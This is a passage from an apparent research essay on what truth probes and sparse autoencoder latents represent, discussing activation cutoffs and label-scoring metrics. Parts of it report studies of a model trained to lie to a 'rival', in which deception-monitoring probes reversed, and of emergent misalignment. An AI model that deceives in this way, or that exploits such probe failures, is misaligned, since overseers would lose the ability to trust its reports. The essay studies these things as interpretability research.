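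Context may also turn the direction along which a model separates true from false, but this wouldn't be enough to show that content is relative to context, since the direction is the vehicle and its content could stay the same. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured this turning in four models. It defined a statement's truth vector as the difference between the model's activations when it is about to give a true response and when it is about to give a false one. The vectors with and without added context were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, though the angle never fell to zero. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors further than context that agreed with it. However, the two responses were produced by telling the model to support or refute the statement, so swapping the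 labels "true" and "false" would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The angles therefore show how context affects the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement is true.

Good reasoning often requires a change of verdict when the context changes, so a truth probe's output can change without any change in the probe's content. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish a model's probability for a hypothesis alone, $P(H)$, from its probability given a premise, $P(H \mid Q)$. If a picture shows four children playing in water, the probability that the children are wet should go up, and so should the probe's output. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but they also responded to irrelevant premises and strings of random characters. In a further test, shifting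 the model's representation of a premise along the truth direction affected where the hypothesis fell along it. This suggests that the models use the direction when they draw inferences, which is some reason to think that it keeps its content from one sentence to the next.

If a model's verdict had really changed, it should also defend its new answer and reason from it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. Truth probes scored these claims on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Training the model on answers written in character raised the claims' scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended 14% of the claims, and it reasoned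 consistently from 35%. Prompting alone also left the scores close to those of other false statements.

Training that caused emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly across many subjects. In one such model, claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on and reasoned from 82% of them. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that playing a role mostly changes what a model says, whereas emergent misalignment also changes what it treats as true.

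This result is hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma, which Lampinen and colleagues attribute to role-play. The experiments used different models, probes and subject matter, and in the conversations the model spoke under its own name, not as Darwin. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, and finding out which would require a study that varied them one at a time.

### What the probe tracked

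The clearest evidence that a truth probe can track something other than truth comes from a small game. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) told a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials can't distinguish them, whatever its accuracy. With a rival they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the prescribed answer will rank every trial the wrong way round when used to detect truth.

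Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials. (AUROC is the probability that a random case with the bit at 1 scores above a random case with the bit at 0, so 0.5 is chance.) Its AUROC for detecting the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe trained on allies and rivals together recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and it may have been detecting a copy of a number stated in the prompt. Still, the result shows that a reversed truth probe does not prove that the truth has vanished from the activations.

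In the conversation experiments, adding opposite-day examples similarly separated the factual answer from the answer the model had been told to give, and the scores still reversed. But it didn't separate truth from what the speaker sincerely believes, because someone playing the opposite game still knows the right answers. A direction for "what the speaker in this conversation holds to be true" would also fit most of the other results. Someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, a person telling a story isn't committed to its truth, and the two sides of an argument hold opposite views.

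That content would be the same in every context, much as "here" has one meaning although it refers to different places. The results with Darwin count somewhat against this proposal, since Darwin accepted the false claims, unless those probes tracked a different quantity. A direct test would be to train a new probe on labelled answers from several role-play conversations and try it on others. If the new probe recovered the truth where the old direction reversed, the old direction had been tracking something else. If no such probe worked, it would be more likely that the verdict had changed.

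### Carrying a claim to a new setting

The main objection to relative claims is that they are of little use where people need them most. An engineer wants a deception monitor to work in conversations that nobody has seen yet, but a relative claim covers only the tested conversations. Relativism also lets a probe's defender excuse any misclassification by saying that the context had changed. This removes errors as effectively as adding their causes to a disjunctive content. Harding lists a shift in the inputs as one source of misrepresentation, but a state can be wrong in this way only if it keeps its old content in the new setting.

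Relativists can reply that naming the context makes a claim easier to refute. It is unclear which failures would count against the claim that a direction represents truth. But a single experiment could refute the claim that it separates true from false answers to general factual questions after ten turns of role-play. This works only if researchers name the context in advance, and in terms that others can check without knowing the right answers, so they couldn't define it as "conversations in which the probe works".

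Researchers can then test how far the claim extends by keeping the probe fixed and changing the setting. Jayabahu tried this with 14 system prompt wordings for a Llama model. A fixed probe had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all of them, whereas probes retrained for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. That variation could easily have been mistaken for a change in what the model represented. But when Jayabahu applied probes trained on a bit stated in the prompt to a bit that the model had to infer, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

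Such failures may even be predictable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some truth directions work across many domains and others in only one, and that a measure of similarity between directions accounts for at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transfer. But finding a direction in the new domain requires labelled examples from it. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have no such examples of deception.

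## What a weak activation means

In the invented example, the bridge latent had a positive activation of 2 or less on 4,000 tokens, and only 200 of them concerned the bridge. Anyone who says the latent represents the bridge has to explain the other 3,800. Perhaps the bridge is faintly relevant to many of them, and the latent has the same content at every strength. Perhaps the latent has a broader content, such as "sights of that city", and the bridge is only the clearest case. Or perhaps the weak activations are noise and represent nothing.

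The four views call for different evidence, and none settles the question by itself. An informational theorist asks what the 3,800 tokens have in common, while someone who thinks that use determines content asks whether the weak activations help the later layers. Someone who thinks content comes in degrees would naturally treat a weak activation as representing a small amount of something, or low confidence that it is present. A relativist can accept one reading for news reports and another for travel writing. But whether an activation is weak or zero depends on the SAE's design.

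### How SAEs decide what counts as zero

Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE that gives each latent a score, $z_i = e_i \cdot x + c_i$, and uses ReLU to set negative scores to zero. Its training objective includes an L1 penalty on the size of activations, weighted by $\lambda$.

This penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate with an SAE that has a single latent. Suppose the activation vector has strength $m$ along the latent's direction, which has length 1, and nothing else. The activation $f$ that minimises the loss $(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is

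$$f = \max(0,\; m - \lambda/2).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 1 produces an activation of 0.5, a strength of 3 produces 2.5, and any strength up to 0.5 produces zero. So the penalty acts as a cutoff, and some weak activations would have been moderate without it.

The gated SAE is the team's remedy. It uses one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how active it is:

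$$f_i = \mathbb{1}[z_i > 0] \cdot \max(0,\; r_i\, e_i \cdot x + k_i),$$

where $r_i > 0$ and $k_i$ are learned. The penalty applies only to the gate score $z_i$, so it doesn't push down the size of an active latent. Both calculations use the same vector $e_i$, so the gate opens when the second score passes $k_i - r_i c_i$. If that value is positive, the activation jumps from zero straight to a number above it.

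Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent an explicit cutoff $\theta_i > 0$. Their JumpReLU function is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, whatever their size. In the one-latent case, keeping the latent active costs $\lambda$, while setting it to zero adds $m^2$ to the reconstruction error. The best cutoff is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 3 stays at 3, but a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. (The ReLU version would have given 0.3.) Doubling $\lambda$ moves the cutoff from 1 to about 1.41.

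In a full SAE, training has to find the cutoff $\theta_i$ indirectly, because moving it slightly changes nothing for almost any single input, which leaves no gradient to follow. The average loss over many inputs does change, and the researchers estimate how much from the inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around the current cutoff. The cutoff settles where zeroing the latent on inputs right at the cutoff would raise the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average.

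A TopK SAE instead keeps the $K$ highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. BatchTopK keeps the $b \times K$ highest scores across a batch of $b$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. After training, researchers replace this ranking with one fixed cutoff for all latents.

The invented example below applies these rules to the same five scores, although real SAEs of different designs would also learn different scores. The JumpReLU cutoffs are 1.0 for the bridge latent, 1.5 for the fog latent and 0.5 for the others, and $K$ is 2.

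| Latent | Score | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Fog | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Ferries | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU drops fog and keeps ferries, although fog has the higher score, because each latent has its own cutoff. TopK keeps fog and drops ferries. Suppose the scores on a second token are 0.3, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.5. TopK now keeps ferries and the bridge. The ferries latent scores 0.7 on both tokens, but TopK sets it to zero on the first and leaves it at 0.7 on the second. The bridge latent is active at only 0.3, because TopK keeps two latents per token and only ferries scored higher. If the two tokens formed a batch, BatchTopK would keep the four highest scores across both, which are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.7 on the first token and 0.7 on the second.

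None of these rules depends on what a latent means. They trade off the accuracy of the reconstruction against the number or size of the active latents, and researchers choose how much weight to give each. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design is also biased towards concepts organised in a particular way, so changing the design can change which concepts the latents correspond to.

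The case for JumpReLU does rely on an assumption about what low scores mean. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate it with a toy example in which a latent's score is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when it is absent. A ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false alarms. Lowering the offset $c_i$ removes them, but it also reduces every genuine activation. JumpReLU removes the false alarms without changing the genuine activations. This is a good solution if low scores are false alarms, but the example only assumes that they are. If low scores marked texts in which the bridge was faintly relevant, the same cutoff would remove real content.

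### How content varies with strength

Arabic script is useful for testing a latent because a computer can recognise it from the characters. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early SAE study, examined a latent for Arabic script in a small one-layer language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Its share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where the activation was above 5. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic script was about 190 times as common as in the text overall, so these activations were not pure noise. But three-quarters of those tokens were not in Arabic script, and the percentages alone don't show whether they had anything else in common.

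Two other latents in the study suggest different answers. One was for DNA sequences, and many of its weaker activations failed the computer test, which counted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the team read a sample of the disagreements, they found that the latent did indicate DNA in all but two. Some sequences contained a space, for example, and in another case the latent was active on a prefix that DNA normally follows. The test had been too strict, and these activations had the same content as the strong ones. The latent for Hebrew, however, was weakly active on other languages with their own scripts. That looks more like broader content, though overlap between the directions for related languages could also produce it.

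Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random start and found a matching Arabic latent. At activations between 0 and 1, it was more specific to Arabic than the original. So some of the original latent's weak activations probably came from accidents in training the first model or its SAE. Repeating the training is a useful check because content that the data made useful to represent should tend to reappear, while accidental overlaps should change.

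To look beyond hand-picked examples, one member of the team rated 412 slices of the activation range from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which came from latents and which from neurons. The slices were evenly spaced between zero and each unit's maximum. Slices with stronger activations fitted the proposed description better. Even spacing gives rare, strong activations as much weight as common, weak ones, so it can make a latent seem to fit its description better than it does on a typical active token. Templeton and colleagues found in a much larger model that the fit also worsened as activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, though critical of their work, accepts that the bridge latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations.

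A more recent example suggests that a latent's content can be broader than its strongest activations indicate. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. One latent activated most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons. At activations between 1.58 and 2.02, the text was about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan, and an operation planned in case negotiations failed. Kerrigan and colleagues describe these phrases as relating to international conflict more broadly.

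Another latent activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle. It activated more weakly on a probe to Venus and the private spacecraft SpaceShipOne, which fit a broader content such as "spacecraft". But it also activated weakly on the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Its weak activations therefore seem to be a mixture, some fitting the broader content and others perhaps responding to the word itself.

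These two latents are illustrations, not a measurement, with six snippets shown for each range. The SAE was also a TopK model that activated exactly 8 of its 6,144 latents on every token, so some weak activations may have occurred only because it had to activate eight latents, as in the invented example.

### Weak activations that the SAE creates

Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations may fit badly because a latent points at a slight angle to the feature it should have captured. Suppose the network has perpendicular directions for a bridge and for fog, and the latent points 20° away from the bridge direction, towards fog. Its score is then $\cos 20° \approx 0.94$ times the strength of the bridge plus $\sin 20° \approx 0.34$ times the strength of fog. A bridge alone with a strength of 6 produces a score of about 5.6, while fog alone with a strength of 3 produces about 1.0. Nearly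 all the strong activations therefore come from the bridge and many of the weak ones from fog, even though nothing in the network has the content "bridge or fog".

Such errors can be systematic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE will mix correlated features if it is allowed too few active latents. They created artificial data from five known features, with an average of two present per input, and correlated the first feature positively with each of the others. An SAE allowed two active latents per input recovered all five features. Another, allowed an average of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the correlations were negative, these latents acquired a negative component instead.

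Latents can mix features because a latent for one feature can also reconstruct part of whatever usually accompanies it, without using another of the allowed active latents. A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With only 5 active latents allowed, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction would have meant picking the wrong one. Allowing 5 active latents corrupted every latent, while allowing 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

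This offers another explanation for the nuclear-weapons latent's weak activations on conflict stories. Articles about nuclear weapons often concern international conflict, so an SAE limited to 8 active latents might put some of the conflict direction into the nuclear latent. To test this, researchers could train SAEs on the same classifier with 8, 16, 32 and 64 active latents. If the weak activations disappeared as the limit rose, they would be poor evidence of broader content in the network. But they might also disappear because the SAE had split one broad feature into narrower latents, so researchers would need to check whether the remaining nuclear latent and a new conflict latent had separate effects on the classifier.

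For language models, nobody knows the true number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it by measuring how much latents overlap with arbitrary inputs, since a clean latent should overlap with few of them. On two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both this measure and performance on more than 100 probing tasks suggested roughly 200 active latents. They report that publicly available SAEs very often use fewer than 100. They also found signs that 750 was too many for some latents and too few for others, so there may be no single number of active latents at which every latent's weak activations are clean.

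### Latents that are often active

A latent that is active on a large share of tokens can reflect something in the model's activations, even if it looks like an extreme case of noise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret, though they made up less than 0.06% of the latents in their SAEs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such dense latents were a product of SAE training. They removed the part of Gemma 2 2B's activations that the dense latents covered, and a new SAE trained on what was left learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the part covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones, so the dense latents came from the activations and not just from training.

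Some dense latents also had an identifiable role, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or affecting how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy combinations of rarer features. Their results also concern how often a latent is active, not how strongly. A latent can be strongly active on a third of all tokens, or weakly active on one token in a million.

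The dense latents are a clear case in which a weak activation has content. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and each pair covers a single line. If $p$ is the position on the line, one latent's score rises with $p$ and the other's rises with $-p$. A weak activation of either then indicates a position near the middle, which may be as informative as a position at one end. With a cutoff of 0.5 on each latent, positions of 0.4 and −0.4 would both produce two zeros, and the SAE would lose a difference that the network might use. When Sun and colleagues looked for position latents, they measured how far the activations pointed along each latent's direction, whether or not the latent passed its learned cutoff, because they thought the direction itself might carry the information.

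### Does the network have a cutoff of its own?

An SAE's cutoff would be easier to defend if the network also ignored small activations. It could do so. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

$$\max(0,\; a + s - 2),$$

where $a$ is the bridge latent's activation and $s$ is the contribution from everything else. When $s = 0$, the neuron ignores the latent until $a$ passes 2. When other clues raise $s$ to 1.5, it responds as soon as $a$ passes 0.5. This network has a cutoff on each input, but no single cutoff for the latent.

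Averaging over inputs could hide such cutoffs completely. If the cutoff $2 - s$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 4, the neuron's average output is $a^2/8$ for activations in that range. A researcher who plotted only this average would see a smooth rise from 0.125 at an activation of 1 to 2 at an activation of 4, with no flat region, even though the neuron is inactive on three-quarters of the inputs when $a = 1$. Weak activations would still have a disproportionately small effect, since an activation four times as large has sixteen times the average effect.

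The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied is poorly suited to finding a cutoff, because their latents describe the outputs of its only layer of neurons, and those outputs affect the model's predictions almost linearly. When they set the Arabic latent to zero, the model predicted Arabic text less well, especially where the latent had been more active. They tested activations near the maximum and others about half as strong, but not the weakest ones. For larger models, they argue by continuity that among small enough activations, stronger ones must have larger effects. Even if that is right, the effect could grow so slowly at first that weak activations made no practical difference.

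Comparisons between SAE designs give some indirect evidence about the effect of removing weak activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured how much worse a language model's predictions became when they replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstruction. At typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to get similar results. Many of the activations in a ReLU SAE must therefore be dispensable, and the weak ones are the obvious candidates. But the gated SAEs had also learned different directions and corrected the shrinkage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing weak activations.

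A cleaner test would keep one SAE fixed, set all its activations below a threshold to zero, and gradually raise the threshold. If predictions stayed just as good until the threshold reached 2 and then got worse, activations below 2 would contribute little. For comparison, researchers could delete the same number of stronger activations at random, or stronger ones with the same total size. Many small activations can matter together even when each is negligible, so researchers would also have to delete them one latent at a time.

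A different test would reduce each latent to on or off by replacing all its positive activations with their average. If predictions stayed about as accurate, the network would not need information about how strongly the latent was active. The bridge latent's strength does carry information, since knowing its activation band reduced uncertainty about the topic more than knowing only whether it was on or off. But that doesn't show that the network uses this information. If predictions got worse, the test might have removed useful information about strength, or it might have amplified noise by raising weak activations to the average. Deleting the weak activations before applying the test would help to distinguish these explanations.

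Training also gives us a reason to expect different activation strengths to carry different contents. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token, and a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network's average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is on for both A and B, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict the next token therefore favours a neuron that is on for both.

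Allowing the neuron an intermediate value improves the result further. Let its activation $a$ be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. The network scores the next tokens by a linear function of $a$, giving A's token $k(3a-4)$, B's token $k(a-\tfrac{1}{2})$ and the other two 0, with $k$ large. A's token scores highest when $a = 2$, and B's when $a = 1$. As $k$ grows, the average loss approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$, because the network now confuses only C and D. A weak activation here means B, rather than noise or a faint case of A. A cutoff of 1.5 would delete that content, even though the neuron would remain perfectly reliable for A.

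This argument is about neurons. Bricken and colleagues expect less of this pressure on an SAE's latents, because SAE training minimises squared error. But the argument shows that a latent's strong activations, even when they are clean, aren't enough to establish what its weak ones mean.

### An experiment to decide between the readings

A single measurement probably can't establish what a weak activation means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for saying that a unit has one meaning, including a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another. An experiment on weak activations should therefore examine both the texts that produce the activations and the effects the activations have.

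Researchers could sample several thousand tokens from each band of the bridge latent's activation, along with tokens on which it is inactive. People who can't see the activations would then sort the surrounding passages into those about the bridge, those that allude to it, those about other sights of the city, and the rest. If the latent has the same content at every level of activation, allusions should be much more common in the weak band than among inactive tokens. If its content is broader, passages about other sights should be common in the weak band. If the weak activations are noise, the weak band should look much like the inactive tokens, or like a mixture of topics that changes when researchers train the SAE again.

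Next, the researcher subtracts the latent's contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, at its ordinary weak strength, leaving the rest of the activation vector alone, and checks whether the model's predictions on those texts get better or worse. Checking only whether words about the bridge become less likely isn't enough. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, a small push along the latent's direction favours the same words whatever caused it, so even an accidental activation would make "bridge" slightly more likely.

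| | Same content, weakly present | Broader content | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the weak band | Allusions to the bridge | Other sights of the city | No stable topic |
| Removing the weak activation | Predictions get worse on the allusions | Predictions get worse on texts about the other sights | Predictions stay the same or improve |
| Training new SAEs with different starts and allowances | Allusions still activate the matching latent weakly | Other sights still activate it weakly | The weakly activating texts change |

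The effects will be small, so the sample has to be large. Suppose removing the activation raises the loss by an average of 0.002 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across tokens. With 100 independent tokens, the standard error is 0.005, which is too large to detect the effect. With 10,000, it falls to 0.0005, putting the effect four standard errors from zero. As a control, researchers should also subtract random directions of the same size, since almost any disturbance may make the predictions slightly worse.

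Researchers can also test whether a latent uses strength to distinguish contents by raising a weak activation to a strong one. If strength does distinguish them, the model should treat a text about another sight as if it were about the bridge. If the latent has a single broader content, the model should instead give more weight to the city's sights in general. Researchers would have to keep the increase within the latent's normal range and look at individual inputs as well as the average, because the cutoff may differ between inputs.

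The answer may differ between latents, and even between tokens in the same band. In the bridge latent's weak band, 200 tokens are about the bridge, and the other 3,800 could be a mix of allusions and accidents. If so, the experiment could estimate the share of each, which would be more useful than a single answer for all weak activations.

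## Does the verdict survive a change of cutoff?

A label's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, can change with the activation cutoff. For the invented bridge latent, the label "the bridge" has an F1 of 0.30 at a cutoff of 0, 0.70 at 2 and 0.45 at 5. A researcher who accepts labels with an F1 above 0.5 will accept this one only at a cutoff of 2. If real labels behave the same way, the informational view has a problem, because moving the cutoff changes nothing in the network.

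### Labels from overlapping areas

The problem is older than SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automatically labelled the units of image-recognition networks. Each unit produces a map of its activation at every location in an image. The team used images whose regions were labelled with over a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, they set the activation cutoff so that the unit exceeded it at 0.5% of all locations. They then compared the area above the cutoff with the area labelled with each concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, the team kept the one with the highest IoU.

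An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the active area and the labelled area are the same size, only about 8% of each needs to overlap with the other. That is still far better than chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the images would overlap on only about 0.5% of each area. Raters also judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, compared with 91% of labels people had written.

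The activation cutoff also limits which labels a unit can receive. If a concept covers a share $s$ of the total image area, and $s$ is larger than 0.5%, a unit whose whole active area lies inside the concept has an IoU of only $0.005/s$. This falls below 0.04 once $s$ exceeds 12.5%. If sky covered 15% of the image area, a unit active only on sky would fail as a sky detector, but it could pass if the cutoff kept the top 2% of locations.

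Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cutoff changes how many detectors each network has, but not how the networks rank. An individual unit can still gain or lose its label when the cutoff changes. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied the method to the later network ResNet18 and found an average IoU of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.04 would accept about 63% of the labels, and a cutoff of 0.08 would accept about 16%.

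### Butterfly detectors that miss butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one category of image, mainly in AlexNet. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if at least three-quarters of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to one category. Others had used class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which compares the unit's mean activation on a category, $\mu_A$, with its mean on all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

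$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

Gale and colleagues also measured how many images of the category a unit picks out before its first mistake, and the unit's maximum informedness, which is the highest value of recall plus specificity minus one at any cutoff. Specificity is the share of other images that stay below the cutoff.

One unit looked like an excellent detector for Monarch butterflies on some of these measures and a poor one on others.

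| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest activations | 98% |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of Monarchs among those 60 activations (recall) | 5% |
| Share of Monarchs with an activation of zero | 6% |

A CCMAS of 0.92 means that, on average, Monarchs activated the unit 24 times as strongly as other images. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarchs, but there were 1,241 Monarchs in total, so F1 at that cutoff is only 0.09. The best recall without false positives was 8%, from a different unit.

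Lowering the cutoff to the point of maximum informedness finds far more Monarchs, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above it are something else. That figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because Monarchs made up only 0.17% of the 721,536 images. An informedness of 0.82 could come from a unit that was active on 92% of Monarchs and 10% of other images, which would give about 1,100 Monarchs and 72,000 false alarms. The unit's poor recall at the higher cutoff is a stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on how common Monarchs are.

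The team also showed volunteers synthetic images generated to activate particular units. In the layer containing the first Monarch unit, they reliably saw an object in the images for only 3% of units. In those cases, the object matched the category of the unit's most activating photograph only 23% of the time.

Units that Network Dissection had labelled did no better. Gale and colleagues examined the top-scoring "bus" units in three networks. None reached 75% precision among its 60 strongest activations, and one had a precision of zero. However, Network Dissection measures where in an image a unit is active, while Gale and colleagues measured which images activate it most. A unit's active region could overlap with buses in street scenes even if the unit responds more strongly to photographs of something else, in which case it would be wrong to use the unit to tell whether a photograph shows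 a bus.

Gale and colleagues call how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector "a terminological point". One standard they consider requires that, at some cutoff, the unit is active on most images of a category and most images that activate it belong to that category. The bridge latent qualifies, since both figures are 70% at a cutoff of 2. But the standard has to be met at only one cutoff, so it doesn't rule out a different label at another.

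### Labels for weak and strong activations

La Rosa and colleagues looked for such changes directly. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found the label with the highest IoU for each range. Labels could combine up to three concepts, as in "black or blue or grey".

In ResNet18, 93% of the labels for the weakest range were uninformative in this way, compared with 37% for the next range and at most 1% for the other three. Untrained networks received similar labels in every range, so La Rosa and colleagues treat them as defaults that the method produces when activations are random. Yet the weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, against 0.09 for the strongest. An IoU cutoff of 0.04 would therefore accept many labels that carry almost no information about the unit.

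Stronger activations often received more specific labels. For example, one unit's labels described streets in increasingly specific settings, but another's changed from a windmill to a closet to an amusement park. The researchers inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% had unrelated labels in different activation ranges, though they warn that this judgement was subjective. An earlier study that looked only at the strongest activations had put the share of units with unrelated concepts at 31%.

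Some of these changes may come from the scoring. IoU favours labels that cover about as much of the images as the activation range does. In the weakest range, the shared area averaged 54% of the active area and 34% of the labelled area, so the labels covered roughly 1.6 times as much as the activations. In the strongest range, the averages were 22% and 18%, so the labels covered about 1.2 times as much. If stronger ranges cover less of the images, IoU will favour smaller concepts there, even for a unit whose content never changes. This could explain a change from "sky" to "building", but it explains a change from "windmill" to "closet" less convincingly.

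### An F1 bar for proteins

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used an F1 threshold to label features of ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. They trained an SAE with 10,240 latents on each of the model's six layers and compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that records where proteins have binding sites and other structures. They scaled each latent's activations to run from 0 to 1, tried cutoffs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and kept whichever gave the highest F1 for each pair of latent and concept. A latent matched a concept if their F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched at least one concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's own neurons.

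Choosing the best cutoff is reasonable when nobody knows in advance where a latent's useful range lies. But with 433 concepts and five cutoffs, each latent had 2,165 chances to pass. Testing on new proteins helps rule out lucky matches, but it doesn't show that a label holds at more than one cutoff. Under the same rule, the bridge latent would pass because of its F1 at a cutoff of 2.

The result can also depend on what counts as a case. One latent was active at just two positions in a type of domain, a protein region, that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was only 1.1% when each amino acid counted as a case, which gives an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a whole domain as found if the latent was active anywhere inside it, which raised recall to 100% and F1 to 1. Their choice makes sense if the label means "this protein contains such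 a domain", but it would be too generous if the latent were supposed to show where the domain begins and ends.

Raising the cutoff could sometimes separate narrow contents from broad ones. Three latents shared a label for one type of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped protein structure, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The highest-scoring latent was specific to that type, while the other two responded to beta barrels more generally. A cutoff of 0.5 gives all three the label, but 0.8 gives it only to the specific one. A low score may also reflect missing labels in the database, however. One latent was active on a protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for the expected structure, and another database confirmed that the structure was there.

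### Measures that need no cutoff

Pearson correlation avoids the activation cutoff by using the strength of every activation. If a label is either true or false of each token, the correlation between label and activation is

$$r = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations on tokens with and without the property, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the activations, and $\pi$ is the share of tokens with the property.

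The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) instead combines the results from every cutoff. It averages precision, weighting each cutoff by the recall it adds. For the bridge latent, the three known cutoffs give approximately

$$0.294 \times 0.98 + 0.406 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.61.$$

A latent that ranked tokens at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.001. AUPRC still depends on the text, and the bridge latent's score falls to about 0.33 in text that mentions the bridge a tenth as often.

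In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for scoring labels. They took labels known to be right and damaged them in two ways. They removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. They also added it to enough random inputs to double its frequency, which imitates one that is too broad. A good measure should give the damaged labels lower scores.

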